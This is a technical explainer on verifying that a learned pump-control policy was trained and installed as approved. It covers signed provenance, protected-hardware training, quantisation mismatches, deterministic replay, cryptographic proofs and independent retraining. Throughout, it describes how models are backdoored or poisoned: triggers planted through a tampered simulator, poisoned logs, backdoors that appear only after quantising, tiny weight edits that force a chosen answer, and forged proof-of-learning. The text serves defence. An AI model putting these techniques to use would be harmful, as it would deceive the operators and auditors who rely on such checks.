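A bill of materials lists the components of a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software, now also cover models, datasets, frameworks and configurations, according to Koch (2026) in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*. Koch also mentions a tool that compiles such lists from running systems, including training jobs, and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. These marks help because a vendor's declaration of a component is weaker evidence than the tool's observation of it.

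A bill of materials, like a stored manifest, helps an operator trace a bad component, and its common format saves work for an operator with 40 policies from five vendors. The water utility has one policy and one manifest, so a bill of materials adds little beyond suppliers' names and a format that other companies' tools can read.

A bill of materials doesn't prove that anyone combined the listed components in the approved way. Kainan and Hershman describe it as a record of composition, not of process. An accurate list could name the right simulator and dataset for a policy even if somebody changed the reward code halfway through training. Koch adds that listing components cannot show that the product meets its requirements. An operator should ask for a bill of materials in addition to the training record.

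### Training inside protected hardware

The training machine's administrator can still alter the policy in memory or falsify the record. Some processors limit this with a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel Labs that runs training in such an environment and produces the provenance record there.

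Before training starts, the hardware computes digests of the firmware and software that make up the environment. Atlas checks these digests against a list of known good values. It also computes the digest of every file that enters or leaves the run. When the run ends, Atlas signs the whole record with a key generated inside the protected environment. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, which links the steps into a chain. A public append-only log stores the results.

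The hardware would then give the utility evidence that the approved software ran on a genuine processor of the expected type and produced the record. An administrator outside the protected environment could no longer replace the pump curve in memory. But like a signature, this evidence doesn't show whether the files are sound, so Atlas would accurately record a run that used a poisoned simulator.

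Spoczynski and colleagues measured a training overhead of less than 8% in all their tests, mostly from producing the records. They call these results preliminary, and they tested only the further training of two existing language models. An 8% overhead would add about 27 minutes to the utility's 5.6-hour run. But a simulator that runs millions of short steps uses the processor differently, so an operator should time its own run before relying on the figure.

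Atlas assumes that the processor and its cryptography have no known vulnerabilities, that the organisations involved protect their keys, and that whoever runs the log and checks the records is honest. It excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. These exclusions matter a good deal if the vendor is the suspect and trains the policy on its own premises, because it then has physical access to the machine. Renting protected hardware from an unrelated data-centre company would separate the party that trains the policy from the party with physical access.

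Protection for graphics processors was also incomplete when Spoczynski and colleagues wrote their paper. The utility's small policy trains on an ordinary processor core, so this gap does not affect it.

### When the signed policy is not the running policy

The controller rarely runs the same file that the training platform produces. An edge device (a small computer near the equipment) or a programmable logic controller may need the policy in another format or compiled for its own processor. The vendor may also quantise the policy, storing each parameter in fewer bits. At one byte per parameter instead of four, the utility's policy would shrink from 289 kB to about 72 kB. Each conversion produces a new file with a new digest, so the signature on the original policy does not cover the file that the controller runs.

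Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured this gap for language models that people run on their own computers. In August 2026, they examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantised models in GGUF, a popular format, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained a model file, none recorded the environment that produced it, such as the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, so nobody could re-derive any of the files from the recorded information alone. For 148 of them, a record of the environment was the only thing missing.

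The environment matters because processors round differently. Some compute *a × b + c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 if rounded once and 0.01 if rounded twice. In the quantiser that Liu and Tsai studied, such small differences change the scale chosen for a block of parameters, and therefore the stored file.

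Liu and Tsai then tried to re-derive eight files from four repositories that published unusually full details. Using only those details, they reproduced one file. After they added the compiler's rounding setting and the publisher's exact choice of format for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one processor type and five on another. They could not recreate the calibration data that guides the quantiser, even from the same source text, so anyone checking a conversion needs the original calibration file and its digest.

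Harmless rounding differences can also hide tampering. In one model, up to about 0.2% of the parameters, or some two million, could change without standing out from normal variation between environments. Liu and Tsai also made tiny changes to the entry for a single word, which got the model to give a chosen wrong answer in two of three trials. None of their statistical tests detected the changes. They conclude that only an exact match is safe to rely on. Turning off the combined rounding operation made exact matches possible for the four formats they compared across two platforms, and the loss of model quality was too small to distinguish from zero.

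Applying this to controllers is an inference, since Liu and Tsai tested only language models and one conversion program. It seems broadly sound, because a control policy is also a set of numbers that software rounds and repackages. The task is in some ways easier for a plant, which has one small policy, one vendor and one known device. But the controller's maker may supply the conversion software as a closed program with undocumented settings. The percentages also can't be assumed to hold for a network of 72,196 parameters.

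### Checks at installation

The simplest precaution is not to quantise. A 289 kB policy may fit on the device as it is, and an operator should ask the vendor to show why it needs to be smaller. If conversion is unavoidable, the vendor should record the converter's version, the compiler and its settings, the target processor and the digest of any calibration file. A second person should then repeat the conversion on another machine and compare digests. If the digests differ, the two people should find the cause before going further, even if both files seem to work.

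Once the digests match, that second person signs the converted file together with its scaling constants and a record of the original policy's digest. A signature from the person who did the conversion would show only where the file came from.

An installed policy can pass the exact-match check and still be harmful. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which a model behaves well at full precision and turns harmful only after quantising, and a conversion done without tampering reproduces the harmful version exactly. The utility should therefore run its acceptance tests on the converted file, on the same model of device that will control the pumps.

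The utility should also run the original and converted policies on the same fixed set of inputs, for example 10,000 past sensor readings plus the extremes of each sensor's range, and compare their pump commands. It might accept a difference of up to 0.1% of full pump speed. This comparison is good at finding scaling mistakes. If a pressure sensor reads up to 10 bar but the converted policy divides by 8, a pressure of 4 bar enters the network as 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the pump commands will probably differ on most test inputs. The comparison will miss a backdoor unless one of the inputs contains its trigger. Signing the inputs and expected outputs lets staff repeat the test after a firmware update.

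Next, the file has to be verified as it loads. Even without an internet connection, a capable edge device can store the utility's public key and refuse any file without a valid signature. Many older logic controllers cannot do this, so the engineer's computer has to verify the file, load it, read it back and compare digests. Using a second computer for the read-back is better because malware on the first could hide a change. Stuxnet infected the computers that engineers used to program the centrifuge controllers and showed the engineers the original code when they read it back.

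Koch recommends rechecking the authorisation immediately before loading, because an approval can be genuine but out of date. If the utility approves a policy on Monday and learns on Wednesday that its pump data were false, the file will still carry a valid signature on Friday.

The utility also needs an earlier signed version to return to if the new policy malfunctions. It should store that version on site with its own scaling constants and test results, since a sensor replaced in the meantime may make the old constants wrong. As with old manifests, the device should accept an older version only with a signed order that names it and soon expires. If the utility can no longer trust any earlier policy, it should return the pumps to the fallback controller, the conventional controller that takes over when the utility rejects the learned policy.

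## Repeating a training run and checking that the result matches

Repeating a training run can expose a swap that the provenance record misses, such as when a training machine uses a false pump curve but records the approved manifest. Someone reruns the training on another machine with the declared inputs, code and random seeds, then compares the new policy's digest with that of the delivered policy. If the digests match, the declared inputs and code produce the delivered policy.

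A match doesn't show that the inputs were clean. A poisoned simulator or a backdoored numerical library in the container image produces the same backdoored policy on both machines. Retraining with different inputs may reveal this tampering, but repeating the run with the same inputs cannot. The vendor's administrator must also have no access to the second machine, since anyone who controls both machines can make the same change to both runs.

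Replay also depends on two honest runs giving exactly the same file, and by default they rarely do.

### Why honest runs differ

Training uses random numbers to set the policy's initial parameters, try out actions, vary the simulator and choose which past experience to learn from. A seed is the number that starts a random generator, and the same seed should give the same sequence. But a training program usually contains several generators. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the machine-learning library, lists separate seeds for Python, the numerical library NumPy and PyTorch itself. It warns that some libraries create their own NumPy generators, which the global seed does not affect. In *Reproducible training*, a forum thread about reinforcement-learning software, one user found that the agent took different actions on a second run until the user also seeded the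 set of possible actions.

The same seed can also give different random numbers on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. They solve this with a generator that computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the hardware divides the work.

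Even without random numbers, the order of additions can change the result, because computers round after each one. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total is then 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split it differently. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs. The correct answer was 0.002, but while an A100 gave 0.0020, an L40S gave 0.

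GPU software is another source of variation. NVIDIA's library for neural networks can time several algorithms at the start of a run and keep the fastest. According to PyTorch's documentation, noise in the timing may cause the library to choose a different algorithm in a later run, even on the same machine.

Parallel simulators cause a different problem. If the utility runs eight simulators at once, their relative speeds vary with whatever else the computer is doing, so their results arrive in a different order on each run. The training program stores the results in an experience buffer as they arrive and picks entries at random by position. Two runs with identical seeds both pick entry 5,017, but that entry may hold data from a winter night in one run and a summer afternoon in the other.

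The simulator's solver can also give different results between runs. Many solvers repeat a calculation until the error falls below a limit, so a difference in the last digit can make one run stop an iteration earlier. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a page in the documentation for the robot-training framework Isaac Lab, says that rigid-body simulations will give identical results on the same hardware and simulator version, but does not guarantee this for cloth or soft bodies, or across different hardware. It also warns that changing physical parameters while a GPU simulation is running can alter the order of operations, and strongly advises setting them before the simulation starts. This is a problem for engineers who vary the plant's parameters between trials. Isaac Lab's guarantee applies to robots, not pipe networks, so the utility has to test its own hydraulic solver.

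### How reinforcement learning amplifies small differences

When a model learns from a fixed dataset, a rounding difference changes its parameters slightly but doesn't change the next batch of data. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine what data it learns from next. If a policy starts a pump whenever its output exceeds 0.5, one run may compute 0.5000001 and start the pump, while another computes 0.4999999 and leaves it off. The tank levels then differ, and the two policies learn from different experience.

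The utility's policy sets pump speeds on a continuous scale, so a difference would enter more gradually, but it would still have many steps in which to grow. Rounding to a 32-bit number causes a relative error of up to about 6 parts in 100 million. If that error grew by an illustrative 10% with every step, it would be as large as the number itself after about 175 of the run's 10 million steps. A large tank would damp many small differences in flow, but training would already have let some of them affect the policy's parameters.

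Two training runs with the same seed may produce noticeably different policies even if nobody has tampered with either. A reviewer therefore can't judge from the size of the difference alone whether tampering occurred, so it is worth the effort to make runs match exactly.

### Settings for an exact repeat

Ordinary tools are probably enough to make the utility's run repeatable bit for bit:

1. Train and replay on the same model of processor, from the same container image. PyTorch guarantees nothing across its own releases, across platforms, or between an ordinary processor and a GPU.
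2. Run one simulator in one thread. If that is too slow, use a fixed number of simulators, wait for all of them to finish each batch, and add their results to the buffer in a fixed order.
3. Seed every random generator, including those in the simulator and in each parallel worker, and list the seeds in the manifest.
4. Turn on PyTorch's deterministic mode, which stops the run with an error if an operation has no repeatable version. Don't choose the option that turns these errors into warnings, because the run may then continue with the unrepeatable version. On a GPU, also turn off the timing of algorithms.
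5. Fix the solver's step size, error limit and maximum number of iterations. Change plant parameters only between trials, while no simulation is running.
6. End the training after a set number of steps, never after a set time, and let nothing else in the run depend on the clock.
7. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy partway through training) at fixed intervals, with its digest.
8. Before the approved run, train for 100,000 steps twice on one machine and once on another, and compare the digests.

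At 500 steps a second, each trial in the last step takes 200 seconds. Mismatches at this stage usually come from a missed seed or setting, which is much easier to find now than after a dispute has begun.

The operator should choose the main seed, and only after everyone has approved the other files. A vendor who chose the seed could train with 1,000 different ones and deliver whichever policy suited it best, and the replay would still match the delivered policy.

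According to PyTorch's documentation, which gives no figure, repeatable operations are often slower. Giving up parallel simulators slows the utility's training more. The run takes 5.6 hours on one core, and eight simulators might ideally finish it in 42 minutes. The longer run seems acceptable because the utility retrains the policy only a few times a year.

### Why a small policy is easier to repeat than a large model

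OPEN-1B is a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, about 22,000 times as many as the utility's policy. Its developer, Gensyn, trained it on 48 GPUs for 27.8 days so that anyone can repeat any single training step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple GPU and get exactly the same bits. To achieve this, Donaghy and colleagues, all from Gensyn, had to fix the order of additions inside each GPU, the order of the training data, and the order in which the GPUs combined their results. By their own measurements, this made training about five times slower than optimised PyTorch. They used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and a 16-bit version on a single eight-GPU machine was 12 times slower.

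One machine can't feasibly replay the whole OPEN-1B run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. But the utility's run fits on one processor core, and an engineer can replay all of it overnight. There are no GPUs to coordinate, so most of the problems Gensyn had to solve do not arise.

Moving the small policy to a GPU would probably make matters worse. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) tested an earlier version of Gensyn's library for repeatable arithmetic and found that it slowed small calculations proportionally more than large ones, because fixing the order of operations leaves more of the GPU idle. Multiplying matrices of size 256, the width of the utility's hidden layers, took about three times as long as with NVIDIA's standard library.

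If a vendor still insists on training on GPUs, the simplest rule is to replay the run on the same GPU model. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service for checking the outputs of AI models that requires this of everyone who runs or verifies a model. The rule fails if the vendor's GPU model is no longer on sale or the auditor owns a different one.

### Matching runs across different GPUs

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a way to get identical training results on different GPU types. In its scenario, a client pays a company to train a model and later becomes suspicious. An auditor repeats the training, and if the results differ, a judge with little computing power decides who is right.

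They first trained models on three NVIDIA GPU types (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), using the same software version, seed and PyTorch deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types produced different models.

One method starts by computing with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after every layer of the network. Hardware differences first appear in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when the trainer's and auditor's results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the numbers round to three decimal places. If the trainer's GPU computes 0.12350001 and the auditor's computes 0.12349999, the first rounds to 0.124 and the second to 0.123, and the two runs diverge.

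The trainer therefore keeps a log of which way it rounds. The log entry for this number is "up", so the auditor also rounds up and gets 0.124, although its own result would have rounded down.

The auditor would introduce new errors by copying every rounding direction the trainer recorded. Suppose the trainer's GPU computes 0.12400001, which the trainer rounds down to 0.124. The auditor's GPU might compute 0.12399999, which also rounds to 0.124, but following the trainer's instruction to round down would give 0.123. The trainer therefore writes "ignore" when a result is very close to its rounded value. Srivastava and colleagues set a separate threshold of closeness for each kind of layer, because some kinds vary more between GPUs than others.

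The method was tested on two models. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, was trained from scratch on 50,000 small images. GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, was trained further on text by Shakespeare. For every pairing of the three GPU types, the trainer's and auditor's models matched exactly. With unoptimised prototype software, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

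Storage is the main drawback. Even with five log entries packed into each byte and the result compressed, the log took up to 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. Coarser rounding reduced the ResNet-50 figure to 91 MB, but at that size 100 passes through the images in batches of 64 would still fill about 7 TB. Nearly all of this data is unnecessary, since the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. With rounding to 27 bits, the auditor needed no corrections in these two tasks, but nobody can know in advance whether the same will be true of another task.

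A dishonest trainer who knew the auditor's GPU type could also exploit the log by working out which results lay near a rounding boundary and choosing which way to round them. Twenty-five such choices allow about 34 million variants of a single step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, because every variant still comes from the correct data and settings. They also found that changing the GPU type moved the model's parameters by a distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133.2. So a client who would accept any data order should have little reason to worry about a few chosen roundings. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where one rounding can change the data the policy is trained on. Srivastava and colleagues leave the effects of a manipulated log to future research.

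For the utility, logging only the calculations that choose actions would take about 1 GB (516 values per step for 10 million steps, at 1.6 bits per value). The hydraulic solver would need similar logging, but it is a separate program that the method does not cover.

### What later work changed

Two of the same researchers, Srivastava and Boneh, later helped build Hawkeye, which needs no log. The trainer works as usual on an NVIDIA GPU, and the auditor uses a CPU to reproduce the GPU's arithmetic exactly. NVIDIA does not publish all the details of that arithmetic, so Badash and colleagues inferred them from experiments. For example, an experiment might have the GPU add two large products that cancel out and one tiny product. Whether the result includes the tiny product shows how many digits the hardware keeps.

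They found that the Ampere generation adds the first eight products in a group to the running total and then adds the other eight. The newer Hopper generation adds all sixteen at once and keeps one more bit. An auditor who knows this can imitate the hardware by adding in the same order. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, the imitation matched the hardware every time.

Hawkeye reproduces matrix multiplication on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but it can't yet replay a training run because Badash and colleagues left integrating it into a full model for later. It is also slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices.

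Gensyn's library makes the trainer and the auditor do arithmetic in the same fixed order. Both then depend on the same software, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A backdoor in that library would affect both runs in the same way, so the results would still match.

| Method | What the trainer has to change | Reported cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Compute in 64 bits, round and keep a log | Training 1.2–1.4 times as long, auditing 1.3–1.7 times, large logs | Two models, three GPU types |
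| Arun and colleagues | Use the fixed-order library | Training 1.7–4.7 times as long | Two language models, two GPU types |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Also fix the order of data and of communication between GPUs | About 5 times slower on 48 GPUs | One language model |
| Badash and colleagues | Nothing | 41–53 seconds per large multiplication for the auditor | Matrix multiplication only |

All four tested neural-network calculations, but none replayed the training of an industrial control policy with its simulator. This gap is another reason for a plant to train on an ordinary processor if it can.

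### Finding the first diverging checkpoint

If a replay doesn't match, the parties can't tell from the final digests where the two runs diverged. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties save digests of the model at fixed intervals and combine them in a hash tree. If the top digests differ, the parties work down the tree to the first checkpoint that differs. The judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. A trainer who doesn't supply a digest in time fails the audit.

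The utility can save 1,000 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps, or every 20 seconds of training. At 289 kB each they take about 289 MB. Suppose the final policies differ because someone swapped the pump curve during the vendor's run. The utility's engineer can halve the search range with each comparison:

| Comparison | Checkpoint | Do the digests match? | First difference lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
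| 1 | 500 | Yes | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | No | 501–750 |
| 3 | 625 | No | 501–625 |
| 4 | 562 | Yes | 563–625 |
| 5 | 593 | Yes | 594–625 |
| 6 | 609 | Yes | 610–625 |
| 7 | 617 | No | 610–617 |
| 8 | 613 | Yes | 614–617 |
| 9 | 615 | No | 614–615 |
| 10 | 614 | No | 614 |

This works because each checkpoint is computed from the one before it, so two runs that have diverged will almost never match again. With only 1,000 checkpoints, the vendor could also send all the digests at once, since the list is 32 kB. Arun and colleagues prefer this for short lists.

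The runs diverged between steps 6,130,000 and 6,140,000. Both parties now restart from checkpoint 613 and record a digest after every step, which takes little more than 20 seconds. Suppose the first difference is at step 6,136,205. Arun and colleagues go further and compare the inputs and outputs of each operation within the step. The utility's engineer might find that both runs sent the same pump speeds to the simulator but got back different flows, which would point to the simulator's files rather than the learning code. At 500 steps a second, the swap happened about 3 hours and 25 minutes into the run, so the utility can ask who had access to the machine at that time.

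Restarting from a checkpoint requires the policy, the state of the optimiser, the simulator and the random generators, and the contents of the experience buffer. The optimiser, which adjusts the policy's parameters during training, often keeps two extra numbers for each parameter, which would bring the total for the policy and optimiser to about 870 MB. The engineer doesn't need to save the whole buffer 1,000 times, because they can rebuild it from a single log of the sensor readings, actions and rewards, which takes about 1 GB for the whole run.

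A mismatch can have causes other than tampering, so the engineer should first replay the run again, preferably on a third machine. If the two replays differ, the run is not repeatable and someone has missed a setting. If they agree with each other but not with the vendor's run, something unusual happened on the vendor's machine, which could be an attack, an undeclared change by an engineer or a memory fault. The utility should not install the policy until somebody has found the cause.

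### Why a near match is weaker

Accepting any replay that comes close would be easier than requiring an exact match. Proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, works this way. The trainer saves checkpoints, and the verifier repeats selected stretches of training, usually those in which the parameters changed most. The verifier accepts small differences because the hardware may have caused them.

Dishonest trainers can use the same allowance to fake these proofs. Srivastava and colleagues cite three papers from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that this is possible, and attribute it to the errors that hardware differences introduce.

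In the utility's case, suppose the verifier restarts training from each of the vendor's checkpoints and allows each parameter to differ by up to 0.001 at the next. A dishonest vendor could change a parameter by 0.001 in the same direction every time and pass all 1,000 checks. Unless the training undid these changes, the parameter would end up 1.0 away from the value honest training would have produced, which is a large shift for a typical network. A verifier that required an exact match would detect the first change.

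Checking only the stretches of training with the largest changes can also miss a backdoor, which may need only a few altered training examples. A later scheme tests whether the model briefly memorised the data it had just seen. It resists several of the known forgeries, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that it applies only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It therefore can't be used to check a policy trained in a simulator.

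Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to choose how much a repeated run may differ from the original. If untampered runs can produce very different parameters, a tolerance wide enough to accept them will also accept many tampered policies. Comparing average reward instead of parameters is no better, because a backdoored policy can score as well as a clean one.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

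In principle, a vendor could prove that it trained a policy correctly without anyone repeating the run. The vendor publishes digests of the data and the finished model, along with a mathematical proof that the declared training on that data produces that model. Checking the proof is quick, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps the data and parameters secret. Either kind of proof gives the same assurance as a replay, so it doesn't show that the inputs were clean.

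The difficulty is producing the proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times as many resources as the computation itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes training as substantially harder to prove than a single use of a finished model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) quote about 15 minutes per training iteration for the proof system Kaizen on VGG-11, an image network. Srivastava and colleagues put Kaizen's time at 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method.

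Some systems are faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second computation on a small image network. It also reports that zkDL, which runs on GPUs, takes less than a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters. However, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives "tens of seconds" for zkDL on a network of that size, so the faster figure is somewhat uncertain.

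If the utility's training makes 100,000 updates, proving them would take about 28 hours at one second each, or nearly three years at 15 minutes each. The utility's policy is much smaller than the networks used for these timings, which should shorten the time. But the timings cover only neural networks, and the proof would also have to cover 10 million steps of a hydraulic solver. Replaying the run takes 5.6 hours, including the solver.

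The newest timings are much shorter because they are for proving how well a finished model performs on an auditor's test data, without proving how the vendor trained it. Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations. For a plant, such a proof would be an acceptance test that keeps the policy's parameters secret, and it would be no better than an ordinary acceptance test at finding backdoors.

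Their procedure requires the trainer to commit to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test data, so that nobody can tune the model to the test. This step is useful even without a cryptographic proof, and the utility can do the same by asking for the policy's digest before it reveals its acceptance scenarios.

A proof of training would be most valuable if a vendor refused to show its simulator or data to anyone. For now, the vendor could more easily give the files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement than produce such a proof. The auditor can replay the run with a compiled solver without seeing its source code.

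## Having a second party retrain the policy independently

Independent retraining is meant to catch problems that replay cannot, such as a contractor's false pump efficiencies or a backdoor in the hydraulic solver. Replay misses these because both runs use the same inputs. In independent retraining, a second party, such as another vendor, a university group or the operator's own engineers, produces a policy for the same task while sharing as little as possible with the original vendor.

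Comparing the second party's policy with the vendor's may reveal poisoning. Installing the second party's policy may avoid it, but the operator then depends on the second party as completely as it did on the vendor, so the comparison is worth making whichever policy the operator installs.

### Compiling a compiler twice

Software has an older and stricter version of this check. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a C compiler that he had altered to plant a backdoor in the Unix login program. The compiler also detected when it was compiling its own source code and added the same alterations to the new copy. He could then delete them from the source, and recompiling the clean source would still produce a tampered compiler. He tried it on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed.

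*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) formally proves that a second compiler can expose this attack. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, which is said to have compiled itself from source code *s*, and T is an unrelated compiler.

1. Compile *s* with T to get a program X.
2. Compile *s* with X to get a program Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A are different files because different compilers made them. But if A hasn't been tampered with, both implement *s*, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling *s* with A produces A itself, so compiling *s* with X must produce a file, Y, that is identical to A. T can be slow and can even contain a backdoor, provided the backdoor doesn't affect the compilations that produce X and Y.

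Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler. GCC didn't match at first, and after a long search he found that its build process was copying one library instead of recompiling it. Even an exact test can therefore raise a false alarm that takes a lot of work to explain. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, which somebody still has to review.

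### Why two good policies differ

Unlike a compiler's source code, which determines what the compiler does with every input, the specification for a control policy sets a goal and leaves the actions open. For example, one policy might fill a tank overnight by running pumps 1 and 2 at 70% of full speed, while another runs pumps 3 and 4 at that speed. If the pumps are alike, both policies earn the same reward, yet their commands differ by 70% of full speed on every pump. The operator therefore has to judge which differences matter.

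Independently trained policies can also share the same mistakes, a problem that Wheeler's method mostly avoids. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had a number of programmers each write a program to the same specification, and ran the programs on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Wheeler replies that his method uses only one pair of inputs, the source code of the compiler and of its parent, and looks for deliberate corruption, which two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to share. A control policy faces an enormous range of inputs, so only his point about deliberate corruption applies to it. If two policies agree about a burst main, both may be wrong, because both teams may have misunderstood burst mains. Their agreement is better evidence against tampering than against error, since unrelated parties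 are unlikely to plant the same hidden behaviour by accident.

### The procedure

Before starting, the operator should have the vendor's run replayed. Wheeler advises a similar check on compilers, as the control in an experiment. The retraining then has seven steps:

1. **Write the task specification.** For the water utility, this lists the 20 sensors and four pump commands with their units and ranges, the limits on pressure and tank level, the electricity tariff, the objective, and the upsets that the policy must handle. It contains none of the vendor's code.
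2. **Decide what the parties may share.** The operator writes down each shared item and the reason for sharing it.
3. **Build or obtain a second simulator.** It should have a different solver, and parameters that somebody else measured. The operator tests both simulators against several weeks of plant data that neither party has seen.
4. **Train.** The second party uses its own reward code and training library, and trains at least five policies from different seeds. It keeps a manifest and a provenance record, as the vendor does.
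5. **Exchange policies.** Each party first sends the operator a digest of its policies, and only then the files. Neither can then copy the other's work or adjust its own afterwards.
6. **Compare the policies** on a machine that the operator controls.
7. **Settle the differences** under rules that everyone accepted before training began.

Step 3 is probably the most expensive. For water networks, one candidate is EPANET, a free hydraulic solver from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Several commercial packages use EPANET internally, so two simulators with different names may share a solver. The operator should ask each supplier what its solver is based on.

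*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) suggests further ways to make the second set of tools different. One is to use old software, because a program released years before the target existed is unlikely to contain an attack on it. Wheeler recommends original media over a fresh download, which somebody could have altered. Another is to change the input without changing its meaning. The second party could shuffle the order of the 20 sensors and rescale their units before the readings enter the training library. A backdoor in the library that is triggered by a certain value in the seventh input would then probably fail.

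### What each shared item lets through

| Item that both parties use | What it lets through | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A backdoor in the solver, or a false parameter | Different solver, separate survey of the plant |
| Historian data | Altered, shifted or missing records | Separate exports, and some readings from temporary instruments |
| Reward code | A weakened or missing penalty | Each party writes its own from the specification |
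| Training library | A backdoor that the library plants in whatever it trains | A library with different authors and dependencies |
| Staff | One dishonest engineer, or one shared misunderstanding | Different people, with no common subcontractor |
| Task specification | A missing limit or a wrong objective | Both parties need it, so two people should review it |

The simulator is the most important thing to keep separate, and separating everything else does little to make up for sharing it. In the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, the tampered simulator shows the policy a trigger. If the policy responds with the attacker's action, it loses nothing. If it chooses any other action, the simulator replaces its commands with random actions for several steps. Random actions do badly at almost any task, so the policy learns to take the attacker's action when the trigger appears, whatever behavior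 the reward code rewards. The main experiments used PPO, but the attack also worked against two other learning algorithms. Two honest parties with different reward code and different algorithms could therefore train policies with the same backdoor if they used the same simulator, and both policies would respond to the trigger in the same way.

Shared data can do similar harm when the policies learn directly from a log. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to perform as badly as possible to find harmful actions. They then added records in which a trigger was followed by a harmful action and a high reward. With 10% of the records poisoned, they trained policies for three robot tasks and one driving task using nine learning algorithms, none of which was immune. Without the trigger, performance fell by only 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, or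 5% of a test run, performance fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. Further training on clean data barely helped.

For the utility, 10% of a year's export is 10,512 rows, which is a lot to alter unnoticed. A historian also stores no rewards, so an attacker would have to falsify the readings that the reward code uses to compute them. The experiment is still good evidence that a second party can't escape poisoned data by choosing another algorithm. Separate exports don't help either if somebody altered the historian itself. The second party can install a portable flow meter for a week to get at least some data from a different source.

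If both parties use the same training library, attacks like the one by Vyas and colleagues can still get through. In that attack, a single compromised component put the backdoor back after a full retraining. The reward code is the easiest item to keep separate because it is short. Staff are harder to keep separate because few people may know the plant well. If the same contractor surveyed the pumps for both simulators, both will contain the contractor's errors, even if they use different solvers.

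### Comparing actions and their consequences

The simplest comparison gives both policies the same sensor readings and measures how far apart their commands are. For a state *s*, the utility can compute

*d(s) = max |aᵢ(s) − bᵢ(s)|*

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the speeds that the two policies choose for pump *i*, as fractions of full speed, and the maximum is over the four pumps. The second party's five policies show how much honest policies differ. If they typically differ by up to 0.3 in a given kind of state, a difference of 0.25 from the vendor's policy means little there, whereas 0.8 needs an explanation. The allowance also gives a saboteur some room, since a policy that wastes 3% of the electricity may fit inside it.

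Work on explaining learned policies offers ways to filter out harmless differences. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) counts a state as diverging only if the two policies take different actions there and those actions lead to different next states. Swapping one pair of identical pumps for another would not count if the tank ended up at the same level. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) compares outcomes over a longer period. Whenever the policies disagree, the method runs each one separately from that state for a fixed number of steps and records where it ends up. With 288 steps, the utility would see a full day's consequences of each disagreement.

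An operator will find more disagreements between the two policies than anyone can read. *I Don't Think So* (2021) ranks them by importance, using the policies' estimates of how valuable each action is. That is risky when one policy may be backdoored, because a backdoored policy has been trained to assign a high value to the attacker's action. Ranking disagreements by their simulated consequences, such as minutes of low pressure, avoids relying on those estimates.

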